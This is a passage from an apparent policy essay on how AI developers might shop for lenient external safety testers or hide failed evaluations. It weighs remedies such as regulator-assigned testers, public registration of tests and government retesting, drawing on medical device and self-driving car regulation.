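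Real tests are rarely independent. If all the testers use the same questions and software, they will tend to pass and fail the same products. Suppose they all give the same verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance of passing any single test is still 20%, but the chance of passing at least one of five falls from 67% to about 44%, halfway to the 20% it would be if the testers always agreed.

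| Testers tried | Chance of a pass if tests are independent | Chance if testers agree automatically half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |

If the tests were identical and always gave the same verdict, a developer would gain nothing from forum shopping, but a second test would also add no information.

Disclosing failed tests works better. Suppose half of all products are safe, and that a safe product passes an independent test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If each product takes one test, a buyer who sees a pass can be 82% confident that the product is safe. If developers can try five testers and hide the failures, almost every safe product will get at least one pass, but so will 67% of unsafe ones, and the buyer's confidence falls to 60%.

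If the developer must disclose all five results, the extra attempts count against it, provided that buyers or regulators look at the whole record. One pass and four failures are about 900 times as likely for an unsafe product as for a safe one.

### Whether AI developers choose lenient testers

It is unclear whether AI developers shop for testers in this way. They have the opportunity, since even the EU's Code of Practice lets them choose their own external evaluators. Outside Europe, a developer that receives a worrying report from one private evaluator could hire another, and confidentiality could keep the public from finding out. Under the Code, this is harder because evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, but only if the developer submits all of them.

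AI developers have had a weaker motive to shop for a lenient tester. AISI and CAISI cannot block a release, so a developer gains little by avoiding the stricter of the two. American developers have repeatedly given AISI unreleased models despite its alarming findings, which a company seeking leniency would be unlikely to do. The motive would grow if developers had to pass a test before selling a model, or if countries agreed to accept a pass from one another's testers. Under China's security assessment, companies already have both the motive and a choice of tester.

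Choosing favourable tests is easier than choosing a favourable tester. Selective reporting may be one reason DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro looked better than CAISI's.

Developers may also go abroad for expertise. A company that brings a model to AISI because AISI's specialists are good at finding flaws is looking for a harder test. The motive can be hard to identify from outside, since a country may offer both skilled testers and light rules. One clue is whether the developer had already failed a test elsewhere or, like Uber in California, refused the conditions.

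Sometimes a government decides where testing happens. If Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because the White House wanted American agencies to test it first, Anthropic was not forum shopping. There may still be fewer independent tests as a result, but stricter rules for developers would not fix that.

A developer may also leave something untested because the test would be a crime, as with image generators and child abuse material in the United States. The developer then has no favourable result to cite and does not know what the test would have shown. If companies later use the British authorisation scheme for such tests, they will have moved to a country that permits them under supervision, rather than moved to avoid supervision.

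### Regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, place such choices in a wider contest in which governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, while companies exploit differences between the rules and sometimes try to capture the regulators. Countries and companies then face a trade-off between the risks of regulatory arbitrage, where a company arranges its business to come under the most convenient rules, and fragmentation, where every country has its own rules and companies must satisfy each separately.

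The notified bodies illustrate the first risk. One certificate opened the whole European market, so the most lenient body could set the standard for everyone. Fragmentation would have prevented this but required many repeated tests. A system for recognising foreign AI tests would involve the same trade-off.

Companies can also exploit legal differences without moving. If the AI Act's research exemptions cover all testing before release, a developer could avoid some European duties by running its riskiest tests early.

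Lancieri and colleagues expect the trade-off to encourage agreements among clubs of countries with similar interests, but they also expect conflicting interests and high stakes to obstruct these agreements and push countries towards isolation. American restrictions on foreign testers in 2026 fit the prediction of isolation, while the Paris Declaration looks like an early club. The argument rests on historical examples from fields such as privacy law and cloud computing. It gives reasons why AI companies might practise arbitrage but doesn't establish how often they do.

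### The case for competition between jurisdictions

Competition between jurisdictions can also improve rules. A government that makes pointless demands may lose companies to one with better rules, and governments can learn from each other's mistakes. A strict tester may attract business because its approval is worth more.

Self-driving cars provide some evidence for this. Pennsylvania's testing permit was voluntary, yet all six developers testing there applied for one. None got it immediately, because the state asked every applicant for more information. Officials told the NTSB that developers valued the permit as a stamp of approval. They also said the Tempe crash had influenced their guidance. Uber applied when it resumed testing in December 2018, with two operators in each car and speeds up to 25 miles an hour.

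California's stricter rules did not drive the industry away either. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car.

Competition works best when the people at risk can see who did the testing and use that to decide what to accept. A buyer of face recognition software can read NIST's published error rates. The pedestrian in Tempe had no say in where Uber tested, and a patient is unlikely to know which notified body certified an implant. Many of the most serious AI risks are more like those of the pedestrian and the patient, because the victims of an AI-assisted cyber attack may not be the developer's customers.

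### Testers assigned by a regulator

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to choose the tester. In the earlier example, this would cut an unsafe product's chance of passing from 67% back to 20%. Assigning two independent testers and requiring both to approve would cut it to 4%. But a safe product that passes each test 90% of the time would pass both 81% of the time, so developers would need a way to appeal.

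Article 106 of the Medical Device Regulation is a partial precedent. Under it, the Commission appoints expert panels to assess the clinical evidence for certain devices. Panel members may not take instructions from manufacturers or notified bodies, and they must publicly declare their interests. But the panels only supplement the notified body that the manufacturer chose, just as the Commission's own experts under the AI Act do not replace the evaluators that developers choose.

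Assigning testers requires enough qualified ones to choose from, and Europe's experience with notified bodies suggests that strict entry requirements can leave few. American export controls and secrecy law would limit the choice further. A regulator could also favour testers from its own country, though choosing at random from an approved list would reduce that risk.

### Registration before testing

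Registration would leave the choice with the developer but make every attempt visible. Before a test, the developer would record the model version, the tester, the subject and the standard for a pass. It would later have to add the result, even if the test failed or ended early. The public entry could omit dangerous questions and answers.

NIST's face recognition tests already work somewhat like this. NIST publishes results under developers' names and limits how often they can submit software, so a developer cannot enter dozens of versions and advertise only the best.

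A register of AI tests would need to define carefully what counts as an attempt. If it included every experiment during development, developers might test less to avoid a record of failures. But they could rehearse privately with the same evaluator if it included only formal tests. A reasonable rule would exempt a developer's internal tests but include any test in which an outside evaluator gets access to a model the developer intends to release.

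Companies can also change their behaviour to improve the figures they report. California required companies to report how often their automated driving systems disengaged, and the NTSB cites criticism that a company could report fewer disengagements by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations. A public count of failed AI tests might similarly lead developers to choose easier tests. The register should therefore show what each test covered as well as whether the model passed.

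### A right to retest

A government could instead accept a developer's chosen tester but keep the right to retest the product. If it independently retested every product, the developer of an unsafe one would have about a 13% chance of finding a lenient tester among five and then passing the official test (67% multiplied by 20%). Retesting only one product in four would leave the chance of approval at about 54%. Occasional retests therefore need serious penalties, such as withdrawal from the market.

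In Europe, a 2013 Commission recommendation similarly called for unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers. Wright explains that contracts with manufacturers should let a notified body withdraw if it can no longer be sure of access. AI institutes would need equally reliable access to models, but AISI has it only for open-weight ones.

Developers should also have a right to a second test, because the first may be wrong, as Singapore's initial school maths score for Llama was. A ban on retesting would have left that error in place. Keeping both results on record, with an explanation of the difference, would let developers correct errors without letting them hide valid results.
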